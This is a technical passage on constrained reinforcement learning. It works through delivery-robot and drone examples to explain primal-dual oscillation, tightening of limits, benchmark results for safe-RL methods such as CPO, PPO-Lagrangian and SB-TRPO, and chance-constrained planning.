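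When the limit on the failure probability is 0%, no policy has any margin. Strong duality still holds for the robot, because a linear program does not need Slater's condition for strong duality, but every multiplier from 600 upwards is optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. Very small limits come close to this case because the margin cannot exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.01%, the bound on the multiplier is at least 10,000 times the reward at stake.

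### The price goes up and down

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can look for the right price by trial and error. In a primal-dual method, it improves the policy at the current price and then updates the price, much as the policy-based agent of Skalse and colleagues does:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Suppose, to keep the example simple, that the robot always takes the best route at the current price. Route A exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the price rises by 0.05η whenever the robot takes it. Route B is below the limit by 0.02, so the price then falls by 0.02η. With η = 100 and a starting price of 0, the robot takes A for 12 rounds, until the price reaches 60. After that it repeats one cycle:

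| Price | 60 | 58 | 56 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | B | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Failure probability | 1% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 1% |

The robot takes A in two of every seven rounds. Over this cycle, its average failure probability and average reward are exactly right, at 3% and 7.14.

The average is right because each update adds η times the excess over the limit to the multiplier λ, as long as λ stays above zero. After T rounds, the excesses therefore add up to λ/η. Here λ never goes above 62, so the total excess never goes above 0.62 and the average excess is at most 0.62/T.

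However, no individual policy solves the constrained problem. Route A fails in 8% of runs, which exceeds the permitted risk. Route B uses only a third of the permitted risk and earns 1.14 less than the best mixture. A smaller η would make the multiplier oscillate less, but the policy would still switch entirely from one route to the other whenever the multiplier crossed 57.1.

Practical algorithms change the policy gradually instead of switching straight to the best response, but they can still oscillate. Lu and colleagues tested a standard primal-dual method on a problem with two actions, where the first earns 1 on the task and the second earns 1 on the constraint. The best policy takes the first action 30% of the time, and the method oscillated around it for 1,000 updates. On another small problem, Ding and colleagues found that the same method finished on a policy that violated the constraint.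 A variant that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller, as in industrial process control, hardly oscillated but earned far less reward than was possible.

### The mixture and the policy in use

The classic theorem for primal-dual methods guarantees that the mixture of all T policies from training comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

If the robot's owner draws a new policy before every delivery, the average failure probability stays at 3%. The theorem covers only this use. If the owner instead draws one policy and installs it on a whole fleet, there is a 2/7 chance that every robot in the fleet fails on 8% of its deliveries. The most common choice is to keep only the last policy, and then the failure rate depends on the round in which training happened to stop. Ding and colleagues add that theorems about convergence in the limit do not help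 much either, because convergence can still be arbitrarily slow and the policy can overshoot at any finite time.

In a small problem, the owner can turn the mixture into a single policy with the same expected totals by averaging the visits, as in the two-door example. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues does this by updating x directly and computing a policy from its average. But x has an entry for every state-action pair, and Ying and colleagues object that such methods become extremely slow when there are many pairs.

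### Methods that settle on one policy

The oscillation comes from the sudden switch between routes. A common way to remove it is to reward randomness by adding to the objective τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. In a problem with one decision, the best policy then takes each option with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where the score is the reward minus the Lagrange multiplier times the cost.

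With τ = 0.1, the robot takes A with a probability of about 52% when the multiplier is 57, 35% when it is 58 and 12% when it is 60. The multiplier now settles at about 58.5, where the robot takes A with probability 2/7 and the failure probability is 3%. A smaller τ reduces the distortion in general problems but makes the switch steeper again, so the algorithm needs smaller steps.

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost exactly for each value of the multiplier before changing it. They then show that one policy update per multiplier step is enough, which makes the method primal-dual. Their guarantee applies to a single policy computed from the final multiplier with a last round of updates, not to the last policy in the training sequence.

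They also make the multiplier decay slightly at each step, at a rate μ, which speeds up convergence. Montenegro and colleagues regularise only the multiplier. Both methods are therefore biased towards breaking the limit. A decaying multiplier stays constant only if the cost exceeds the limit by enough to offset the decay, so C(π) − d = μλ. For the robot, a decay of μ = 0.0001 and a multiplier of about 58 leave the failure probability at about 3.6%. The theorems allow for this bias, and in them μ shrinks together with the permitted error.

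The table compares guarantees for a single policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. The rates give the number of policy updates to reach an error of ε in both the reward and the constraint. They omit logarithmic factors, except in the second row.

| Method | Updates | Every state must be a possible start | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, with entropy | 1/ε⁶ | Sources differ | Proved for one limit |
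| Ding and colleagues, optimistic updates | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Proved for one limit; all optimal policies visit states equally often; the constant depends on the problem |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | No | Near-exact solution at every price |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price step | 1/ε³·⁵ | No | A first policy close to the best one for the starting price |

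Without the good first policy, the last rate becomes 1/ε⁵. Making two policy updates per multiplier update improves it to 1/ε²·⁷⁵, and making more brings it closer to 1/ε². All the results by Lu and colleagues assume Slater's condition. They cite only one earlier method with an explicit rate for several constraints and no condition on the starting states. That method, by Müller and colleagues (2024), applies to runs of fixed length and needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates.

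The condition on starting states, called coverage, requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. For a delivery robot that normally starts at the depot, some runs would have to start on a staircase or in the middle of a collision. Earlier proofs use coverage to infer good performance in each state from good average performance, and their constants grow as the least likely starting state becomes less likely. Lu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the policy's error in the worst state from the outset. According to their comparison, the 1/ε⁶ result also needs coverage, but Ding and colleagues state only Slater's condition for it and say that the starting states need not be exploratory.

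Even without the coverage assumption, the theorem's rates require exact Q-values in every state, and the version with estimated Q-values requires a bound on the largest error anywhere. An agent that learns from experience can meet that bound only if it visits or simulates enough of the states. Lu and colleagues did not test the case without coverage. Their experiments all had coverage because every run started in a random state. On their two grid problems, with 21 and 25 states, their method approached the best reward and zero violation faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating.

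For larger problems, Lu and colleagues use a policy that is log-linear in features of each state and action. The rate of 1/ε³·⁵ holds if the features can represent the Q-values with an error of order ε⁴, which is of order 10⁻⁸ for ε = 0.01. This is less demanding than the ε⁸ or ε¹⁶ in some earlier results, but a designer would struggle to verify it for a real robot. The theorem also does not cover neural networks.

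### What an error of ε does to a small limit

An error of ε means the policy may exceed the limit d by up to ε. If the limit on failure is 3%, an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of 4%, which many owners could accept. If the limit is 0.1%, the same error allows 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Safety therefore depends on the ratio of ε to d, which does not appear in the theorems.

To keep the excess within a tenth of the limit, ε has to be 0.003 for a limit of 3% and 30 times smaller, 0.0001, for a limit of 0.1%. At a rate of 1/ε², the number of updates grows 900-fold, and at 1/ε³·⁵ it grows about 148,000-fold. These factors are only upper bounds on the work, and they leave out the constants, which grow as the Slater margin shrinks.

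The rates also leave out the runs needed to estimate C(π), because they assume exact values. Estimating a failure probability near 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 runs. A primal-dual method needs such an estimate each time it updates the Lagrange multiplier, though it can use rougher estimates if it changes the multiplier slowly enough for the errors to average out.

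In Lu and colleagues' version of Deep Sea Treasure, the agent collects a constraint reward of 1 at every step except on a landmine, for a maximum discounted total of 10. The limit requires at least 9.99, so the agent may lose only 0.01. For every method, they chose the settings that earned the most reward among those with a violation of at most 0.001. This tolerance is only 0.01% of the maximum total, but it is 10% of the permitted loss.

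### Training against a stricter limit

A designer can allow for such errors by tightening, which means training against a limit of d − κ. If the robot's owner sets the limit to 2% instead of 3%, the best mixture takes A with probability 1/7 and earns 6.57 instead of 7.14. A policy that misses the stricter limit by up to one percentage point still meets the original one. The loss of 0.57 equals the multiplier of 57.1 times the tightening of 0.01, so the owner can use the multiplier to predict how much reward a small amount of tightening will lose.

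Mixing the best policy with a safer one gives a general bound on the loss. If the safer policy's expected cost is φ below the limit, using it in a fraction κ/φ of runs lowers the expected cost by at least κ. The loss is then at most κ/φ times the difference in reward between the two policies. The robot could reach 2% by staying at the depot on one run in three, at a loss of 2.38, so the bound can be far from tight. Bai and colleagues prove the bound for κ up to φ/2 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, with totals scaled by 1 − γ.

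They use this to show that an algorithm can achieve zero constraint violation with on the order of 1/ε² samples, where the best earlier result needed 1/ε⁵. The theorem requires that the agent can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as in a simulator. The violation is also zero only in expectation over the randomness of training, so one training run may produce a policy that fails 4% of the time if others produce safer ones. In their test, a queue with room for five customers, tightening kept the average constraint values over 200 training runs above the required level, at a similar reward.

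Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy itself can meet the limit, which is closer to what an owner wants. They show that a suitable amount of tightening exists once ε is small enough, but a designer still has to find it. Ying and colleagues obtain zero violation with a similar pessimistic term, and the gap in reward shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of updates. This is the same rate as without the term.

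Tightening is hardest when the limit is small, because some policy must still be able to meet the stricter limit. If the limit is 0.1% and the algorithm's error is 0.2 percentage points, no stricter limit can make up for the error. In the theorem by Bai and colleagues, the number of samples grows as 1/φ². Their scaling increases this number for rare events, since a failure that has a cost of 1 and happens at most once adds no more than 1 − γ to the total. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% becomes 0.0003 in their units, so φ is at most 0.0003 and 1/φ² is above 11 million, even if a policy with no risk exists.

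### Violations summed over training

All these guarantees concern a policy that emerges at the end. If the agent learns in the real world, failures during training matter too, and theorists measure them by adding up the excess over all T training episodes:

Σₜ (C(πₜ) − d)

If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average excess goes to zero. But the terms can be negative, so episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. In the robot's case, the sum is 0.6 after the first 12 rounds and returns to 0.6 after every complete cycle. After 1,000 cycles, the robot has made 7,012 deliveries, 2,012 of them on route A.

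The version without cancelling counts only the episodes above the limit:

Σₜ max(0, C(πₜ) − d)

Each delivery on route A adds 0.05 to this sum, so the sum is about 100.6 after the same 7,012 deliveries and keeps growing in proportion to T.

The appropriate sum depends on who bears the risk. Over the 7,012 deliveries, the robot's expected number of failures is about 211, compared with about 210 at a constant 3%. An insurer who pays for each failure therefore has no reason to object to the cancelling, but a resident of the street along route A does, because a safe delivery elsewhere doesn't make that street safer. If the sum without cancelling grows more slowly than T, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount must go to zero, which rules out the robot's endless cycle.

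Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved a bound in which episodes that satisfy a constraint with room to spare do not cancel out violations in other episodes. It applies to an agent that estimates the transition probabilities and solves a linear program before each episode. Their bound for primal-dual agents, which need less computation, allows cancelling. Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved a bound without cancelling for a regularised primal-dual method, whose summed violation over T episodes grows at most as T^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved the rate to √T, at which halving the average violation takes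 four times as many episodes.

Even these bounds permit violations early in training, such as the robot's first 12 deliveries on route A. *DOPE* (Bura and colleagues, 2022) prevents violations in every episode with high probability. Before learning starts, the designer has to supply a policy whose cost is below the limit by a known margin, such as keeping the robot at the depot. The agent begins with this policy and moves away from it only as far as a pessimistic estimate of the cost allows.

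## Constrained deep reinforcement learning on safety benchmarks

Most guarantees for constrained MDPs assume exact values or a finite list of states. A simulated car that observes 72 numbers at every step has no such list, so researchers represent its policy and value estimates with neural networks. Constrained deep reinforcement learning keeps the goal of the constrained MDP, but nobody can solve the problem exactly, so researchers have to test whether a trained policy stays within its limit.

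### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). CPO predicts what a new policy will cost before the agent adopts it. The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than the current policy πₖ does on average. For a nearby policy π, the predicted cost is

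L(π) = C(πₖ) + E[(π(a | s)/πₖ(a | s)) A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy visits. The formula leaves out one effect, which is that a new policy also reaches different states. It is therefore accurate only for small changes, and CPO keeps every update inside a trust region. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of action probabilities differ, may be at most δ on average.

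Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight lines. For a change Δ in the parameters, it solves

maximise g · Δ subject to C(πₖ) + b · Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix F measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, the limit is 25, g is (3, 4), b is (10, 0), and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. The best step depends on the current cost:

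| Current cost | Step | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | (0.020, 0.098) | 25.0 | +0.45 |
| 25.5 | (−0.050, 0.087) | 25.0 | +0.20 |
| 27.0 | (−0.100, 0) | 26.0 | −0.30 |

In the last row, no step inside the circle brings the cost down to 25. CPO then switches to a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores the reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot. If the update satisfies the predicted constraint, then

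C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The theorem thus allows a violation at every update, although the permitted excess does not build up from one update to the next. It is also very large. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, run CPO with the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for which the permitted excess is 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1, the policy may exceed its limit by 140. An agent that paid a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted cost of 100, so the theorem excludes nothing. It also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution, and CPO has neither.

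### PPO with a Lagrange multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with a primal-dual method. PPO keeps updates small by clipping the ratio π(a | s)/πₖ(a | s) to a narrow range around 1. The Lagrangian version also updates a multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, using the cost measured in each batch of runs. Because PPO-Lagrangian does not predict whether a policy update will break the limit, it raises the penalty only after the agent has exceeded the limit. This delay contributes to the oscillation described earlier.

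Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat the Lagrange multiplier as the output of a PID controller. The usual update corresponds to the integral term, which adds up all past excesses of cost over the limit. The proportional term responds to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. If the cost climbs from 20 to 24 under a limit of 25, the derivative term can raise the multiplier while the usual update is still lowering it.

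CPO needs second-order calculations with F, whereas PPO-Lagrangian needs only ordinary gradients and one extra number, the Lagrange multiplier. But until the multiplier converges, the policy may be far above or below the limit.

### What a limit of 25 means

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and Ji and colleagues extended it as Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. In a typical task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a hazard. In other tasks, it incurs a cost for leaving a permitted area or moving too fast. Researchers average the total cost per episode and usually compare it with a limit of 25.

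A limit of 25 on expected episode cost allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode where each step costs 0 or 1. It doesn't restrict the probability of failure, because the expected number of unsafe steps is only an upper bound on that probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. A robot can touch a hazard in every episode and still stay well below the limit.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods kept costs near the limit fairly reliably, while CPO exceeded it on nearly all the tasks because of approximation errors. This finding is now of historical interest because later studies use other tasks, longer training and many more methods.

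### CRAX

The broadest recent comparison is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026). *CRAX* runs both simulation and learning on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. This speed let the team train every method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, and in another a six-legged robot must keep some of its feet off the ground.

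The experiments covered seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, but not CPO, with a cost limit of 25 throughout. In the table, a task counts as met if the average cost was below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks met, of 24 | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 25.3 |
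| PPO with a PID controller | Adjusts a multiplier faster | 19 | 26.5 |
| FOCOPS | Solves a problem much like CPO's with simpler gradients | 20 | 32.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 17 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | Reduces cost above the limit and raises reward below it | 14 | 36.3 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 480.5 |

PPOCost uses a fixed penalty, the approach criticized in the first section. Its penalty weight was 1 on every task, but its average cost ranged from 0.4 for the humanoid with a speed limit to 418 for a robot pushing a block among hazards.

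PPOSauté penalizes the agent for exceeding a budget, much as in Tercan and Prabhu's example of a driver with a toll budget, and the size of the penalty again strongly affects the results. On Point Goal, where a small robot collects goals among hazards, a penalty of 1 gave a cost of 93.6 and a reward of 34.6. A penalty of 20 reduced the cost to 12.2, but the reward dropped to −11.2.

The two multiplier methods exceeded the limit only slightly, PPO-Lagrangian by 0.3 on one task and the PID version by at most 1.5 on five. Since these methods steer the cost towards the limit, many of their average costs end up close to 25, and a difference of a few tenths can determine whether a task counts as met. Training with a limit of 24 would probably turn most of these misses into passes. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian reliably followed limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit by 10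 reduced the reward more than raising it by 10 increased it, as expected from the linear program for CMDPs.

A robot can stay within the cost limit and still do its task poorly. On the hardest version of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0, both within the limit. FOCOPS met the limit on every task with the six-legged robot but earned at most 0.4, compared with 16.6 for P3O on the easiest version. Some of these gaps come from the settings. When Tomilin and colleagues narrowed PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing the block rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just below 25.

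The table also doesn't show differences between seeds, because each cost is an average over ten training runs. With an average of 24.9, nearly half the runs could have produced a policy above the limit. In a separate test with up to 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues measured how the precision of the average depends on the number of seeds. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. These figures pool rewards and costs, but if the interval for cost alone were ±30%, it would run from about 17 to 32 for a reported cost of 24.9. With three seeds, a common number in older papers, the average interval was ±40%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the interval was narrower than with all 20.

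The main text refers to 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix attributes the reported costs to training runs, so it is not entirely clear which policy the costs describe. This matters if the policy takes more random actions in training than in use.

Violations were much larger during training than at the end. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods exceeded their limits on average over all of training, on the easiest level. On the humanoid's speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget of 25, and both multiplier methods also broke the limit during training, though all four methods met it at the end. As its designers intended, the PID controller had smaller violations than plain PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method had any.

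Tomilin and colleagues built the benchmark and rewrote the algorithms for it, but they mostly evaluated other people's methods. In the next three studies, the researchers test their own methods.

### Rewarding distance from the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that penalty methods such as P3O do nothing until the agent reaches the limit. Their method, IP3O, also gives a small bonus for staying below it. With x as the predicted cost minus the limit, it adds η times the following penalty to the loss:

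- x, if x is at least 0
- α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is below 0

Below the limit, the penalty is negative and acts as a bonus. It levels off at −α, so an agent far below the limit gains almost nothing by becoming even safer.

Their first theorem states that minimising this loss solves the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, λ\*. The delivery robot, for which λ\* is about 57.1, is a counterexample. If η is twice that and α is 0.01, minimising the loss makes the robot fail in 2.3% of runs instead of the permitted 3%, and earn 6.75 instead of 7.14. The proof does not account for the fact that a bonus with too steep a slope pushes the agent away from the limit. In this example the failure rate ends up α ln(η/λ\*) below the limit, so the bonus in effect tightens the constraint.

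That formula also helps to explain the experiments. Hazra and colleagues used a limit of 25 on three groups of tasks, with a different α for each:

- **Speed limits for four walking or swimming robots (α = 0.5).** They report that IP3O kept to the limit, while FOCOPS and PCPO, a relative of CPO, earned more on two robots but struggled to find a feasible policy.
- **Goal and button tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (α = 0.1).** IP3O earned good rewards but, by their own account, frequently violated the limit. Its total violation was slightly above that of the best method.
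- **Bullet Safety Gym, with circling, collecting and reaching tasks (α = 1.0).** Violations were negligible except when a car had to reach targets, and rewards were slightly lower.

With α = 0.1, even an η ten times the best multiplier would give a margin of only 0.23 on a limit of 25, too small to absorb much noise. In the main paper, Hazra and colleagues plot their results instead of tabulating them, and do not say whether the costs come from training or separate tests. The evidence supports their ranking of methods more than any exact violation rate. They also changed α between groups of tasks, so a new user would have to find a suitable value before relying on the limit.

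### Survival in place of a budget

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give up the cost budget altogether. In their method, a step with cost c multiplies the value of that step and everything after it by

exp(−λc),

where λ is now a fixed severity, not a Lagrange multiplier. One can read this factor as the probability that the run survives the step. The agent learns as if a violation might end the run, although the simulator carries on. The constraint is that the survival probability, at a random time that the discount factor determines, must reach a chosen level.

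This suits limits that must hold at each moment, such as the force on a knee, because one careful step does not make up for a damaging one. A budget is better for resources such as fuel, which can be saved and used later. Milosevic and colleagues developed the method mainly for simulated walking. On a humanoid with 90 muscles, it matched human gait about as well as an earlier specialist method (62.9% against 64.6% over three seeds) and reached its best result after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million.

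However, Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. At λ = 0.2, once an agent has incurred a cost of 25, the rest of the run counts for only exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its normal value, so another thousand violations make almost no difference to the agent. Milosevic and colleagues also show that if the accumulated cost at the random time follows an exponential distribution, an expected discounted cost of at most d is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd). For d = 25 and λ = 0.2, this minimum is one in six.

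They tested this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost limit of 25. In the combined results, both versions of their method had substantially lower cost than an unconstrained learner and kept a competitive reward. Two robots with speed limits came closest to the exponential case. On a task where a car has to press buttons, one version with a fixed λ either exceeded the limit or lost nearly all its reward.

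On the Point Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, neither version met the limit after one million steps. After three million, one version had an average cost of 23.3 with a spread of 11.4. The average is within the limit, but a run one spread above it would have a cost of about 35. Readers cannot see such a case in scores combined over eight tasks, so those scores are of little use for estimating how often a user would end up with an unsafe policy.

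### When the limit is zero

A cost limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. Wagner and colleagues argue that using a positive limit in the second case confuses what the designer wants with a setting that makes learning easier. They set the limit to zero, so every violation counts as a failure. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, so constraining the average cost to zero is equivalent to constraining the failure probability to zero.

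A limit of zero causes problems for both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. In PPO-Lagrangian, the measured excess over the limit can never be negative, so the multiplier never falls. If the multiplier starts small, the agent may remain unsafe for a long time, and if it becomes too large, it stays too large. CPO may spend most of training on recovery steps that ignore the reward, as long as any violation remains likely.

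Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show that recovery can permanently limit an agent's reward. The agent earns its reward by entering a room, where one action may cause harm and another is safe. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But as long as the agent might take the harmful action, entering the room raises the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering, and the trust region keeps the probability of the harmful action above zero. An agent that starts by entering half the time can never earn more than half the best reward.

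At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it, which leaves room to improve the reward. In practice, it mixes the step that is best for reward with the step that is best for cost. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so it consists of five-sixths of the cost step and one-sixth of the reward step.

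Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest attainable level for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest level attainable at that cost. For the neural-network version, they prove only that, with exact gradients, a small enough step lowers the cost. The reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the cost-reducing step does not oppose the reward gradient.

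SB-TRPO was compared with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million training steps. Besides average cost, the results include the share of episodes without any violation, which most benchmark studies omit. The table gives the results for six methods on the hardest version of Point Goal. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, and CUP corrects each update by projection.

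| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

Here a negative reward means that the robot moved away from its goals on balance. CPO and C-TRPO had negative rewards on five of the seven tasks. In Wagner and colleagues' videos of a car that should drive in circles, the car mostly rolled back and forth near the centre under both methods. Robots trained with CUP and FOCOPS kept earning reward on Point Goal but touched hazards constantly.

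No method brought the average cost close to zero on the four goal and pushing tasks. The lowest was 4.2, and the highest share of clean episodes was 93%, both for CPO with a car pushing a box. Across all 77 combinations of method and task, the table shows an average cost of exactly zero only once, for CPO with a hopping robot under a speed limit.

An owner who accepts a failure probability of 3% could compare SB-TRPO's failure rates directly with that limit. It failed in at most 2% of episodes on three tasks (circling and the two speed limits) and in 21% to 34% on the other four. CPO also met the 3% limit on those three tasks, so SB-TRPO's only advantage there is higher reward, on two of them. These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, although Wagner and colleagues care about the safety of the deployed policy. Fifty episodes from each of five seeds are also too few to confirm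 a low failure rate.

Seeds sometimes gave extremely different results. For the hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 60% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across seeds. Three seeds that never violated the limit and two that always did would give about these numbers, and the average would then describe none of the five policies.

Wagner and colleagues also reran four existing methods with a looser cost limit of 15. For a swimming robot with a speed limit, CPO's share of clean episodes then fell from 99% to 0.1%, which an average cost of 15 permits. On Point Goal, the looser limit helped C-TRPO reach 66% clean episodes and a score of 1.2 when episodes with a violation count as zero reward, close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. Part of SB-TRPO's lead on that task therefore comes from comparing it with methods at a stricter limit that they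 handle badly. Wagner and colleagues also tuned β but ran the other methods with default settings.

The fraction β plays much the same role as the limit it was meant to replace. In theory, any value between 0 and 1 leads to the same result, but in the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly. A β of 0.75 gave 68% clean episodes on Point Goal with one advantage estimator and 51% with another. A designer can therefore use β to make a policy safer but not to specify how safe it must be. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy is deployed.

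## Chance-constrained planning with a known model

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate a policy's failure probability before the agent acts, and reject any policy that exceeds the limit. This isn't possible when training a neural network under a constraint, where the only way to find out how often it fails is to run it. Planners usually work with a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of failing at any point in the run. Calculating this probability exactly is often too slow, so they use upper bounds, estimates and partial searches. The choice of method determines how much reward the planner gives up and whether the policy actually stays within the limit.

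### Dividing the permitted risk

Suppose a run has N stages, and let Fᵢ be the event that the agent fails at stage i. Boole's inequality states that

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_N) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_N).

The sum counts a run twice if it fails at two stages, so it can be too high but never too low, whether or not the stages are independent. A planner that must keep the total failure probability at or below Δ can therefore give each stage an allowance δᵢ, as long as the allowances add up to at most Δ. Thresholded Q-learning gave each of ten stages the full 3%, so the total reached 26%.

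For example, a delivery drone might have to fly past three buildings with a total collision probability of at most 3%. At each building, the wind pushes it sideways by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The planned path has to stay 2.33 metres from a building's wall to limit the risk there to 1%. Each metre of margin adds 10 seconds to the flight at the first building and 1 second at each of the other two.

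| Allowances | Margins in metres | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 27.9 s |
| 2.6%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 1.94, 2.88, 2.88 | 25.2 s |
| 0.2%, 0.2%, 2.6% | 2.88, 2.88, 1.94 | 33.6 s |

The drone should take most of its risk at the first building, where flying close saves the most time. Starting from the equal split, moving 0.1 percentage points of risk from the second building to the first saves about 0.36 seconds at the first and loses about 0.04 at the second. The saving shrinks as the first building's allowance grows, and the split in the second row is close to the point where moving more risk gains nothing.

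If the errors at the three buildings are independent, the equal split has a true failure probability of 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, so Boole's inequality leaves almost none of the permitted 3% unused. If a steady wind instead causes the same error at all three, the drone fails at every building or at none, so the true probability is 1% and the margins are wider than they need to be.

### Choosing the path and the split together

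Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, optimise the split for vehicles that move through continuous space. Their model is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ holds the vehicle's position and velocity, uₜ is the control input and wₜ is a normally distributed disturbance whose spread the planner knows. A fixed feedback rule corrects part of each deviation during the run. The position at every step is then normally distributed too, and the planner can calculate its spread in advance.

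This turns a condition on a random position into one on the planned path. Let the wall be the line h · x = g. The vehicle stays on the correct side with probability at least 1 − δ exactly when its planned position x̄ satisfies

h · x̄ ≤ g − m(δ),

where m(δ) is the margin, 2.33 standard deviations for a risk of 1%. The margin is a convex function of δ up to 50%, so with a convex objective a standard solver can find the best path and the best split at the same time.

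The calculation assumes that the motors can always deliver the correction the feedback rule computes. After a large gust they may be unable to, and the position is then no longer normally distributed. Ono and colleagues treat such a shortfall as another kind of failure and reserve part of the risk allowance for it.

Obstacles make the problem much harder. To stay outside a rectangle, the vehicle must be beyond at least one of its four edges. At every time step, the planner picks one edge and keeps the vehicle beyond it with the required probability, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Each combination of choices is a separate convex problem, and ten steps with one rectangle already give about a million combinations. The team's algorithm, NIRA, calculates a lower bound on the objective value that is quick to compute for a group of combinations, and discards the group if it cannot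 improve on the best plan found so far. Computing time still grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. The complete planner, p-Sulu, also decides when the vehicle should reach each goal.

### How much of the allowance the plans use

Ono and colleagues tested NIRA on a vehicle that crosses a square in ten steps, with an obstacle in one of 100 random positions and a failure limit of 1%. They estimated the failure probability of each plan from a million simulated runs.

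| Method | Failure probability | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIRA | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Equal split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Particle Control, 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

The equal split used less than 2.5% of the permitted risk, presumably because most of its allowances went to steps where the vehicle was far from the obstacle. NIRA found a plan with a lower objective value in all 100 cases but took about 130 times as long.

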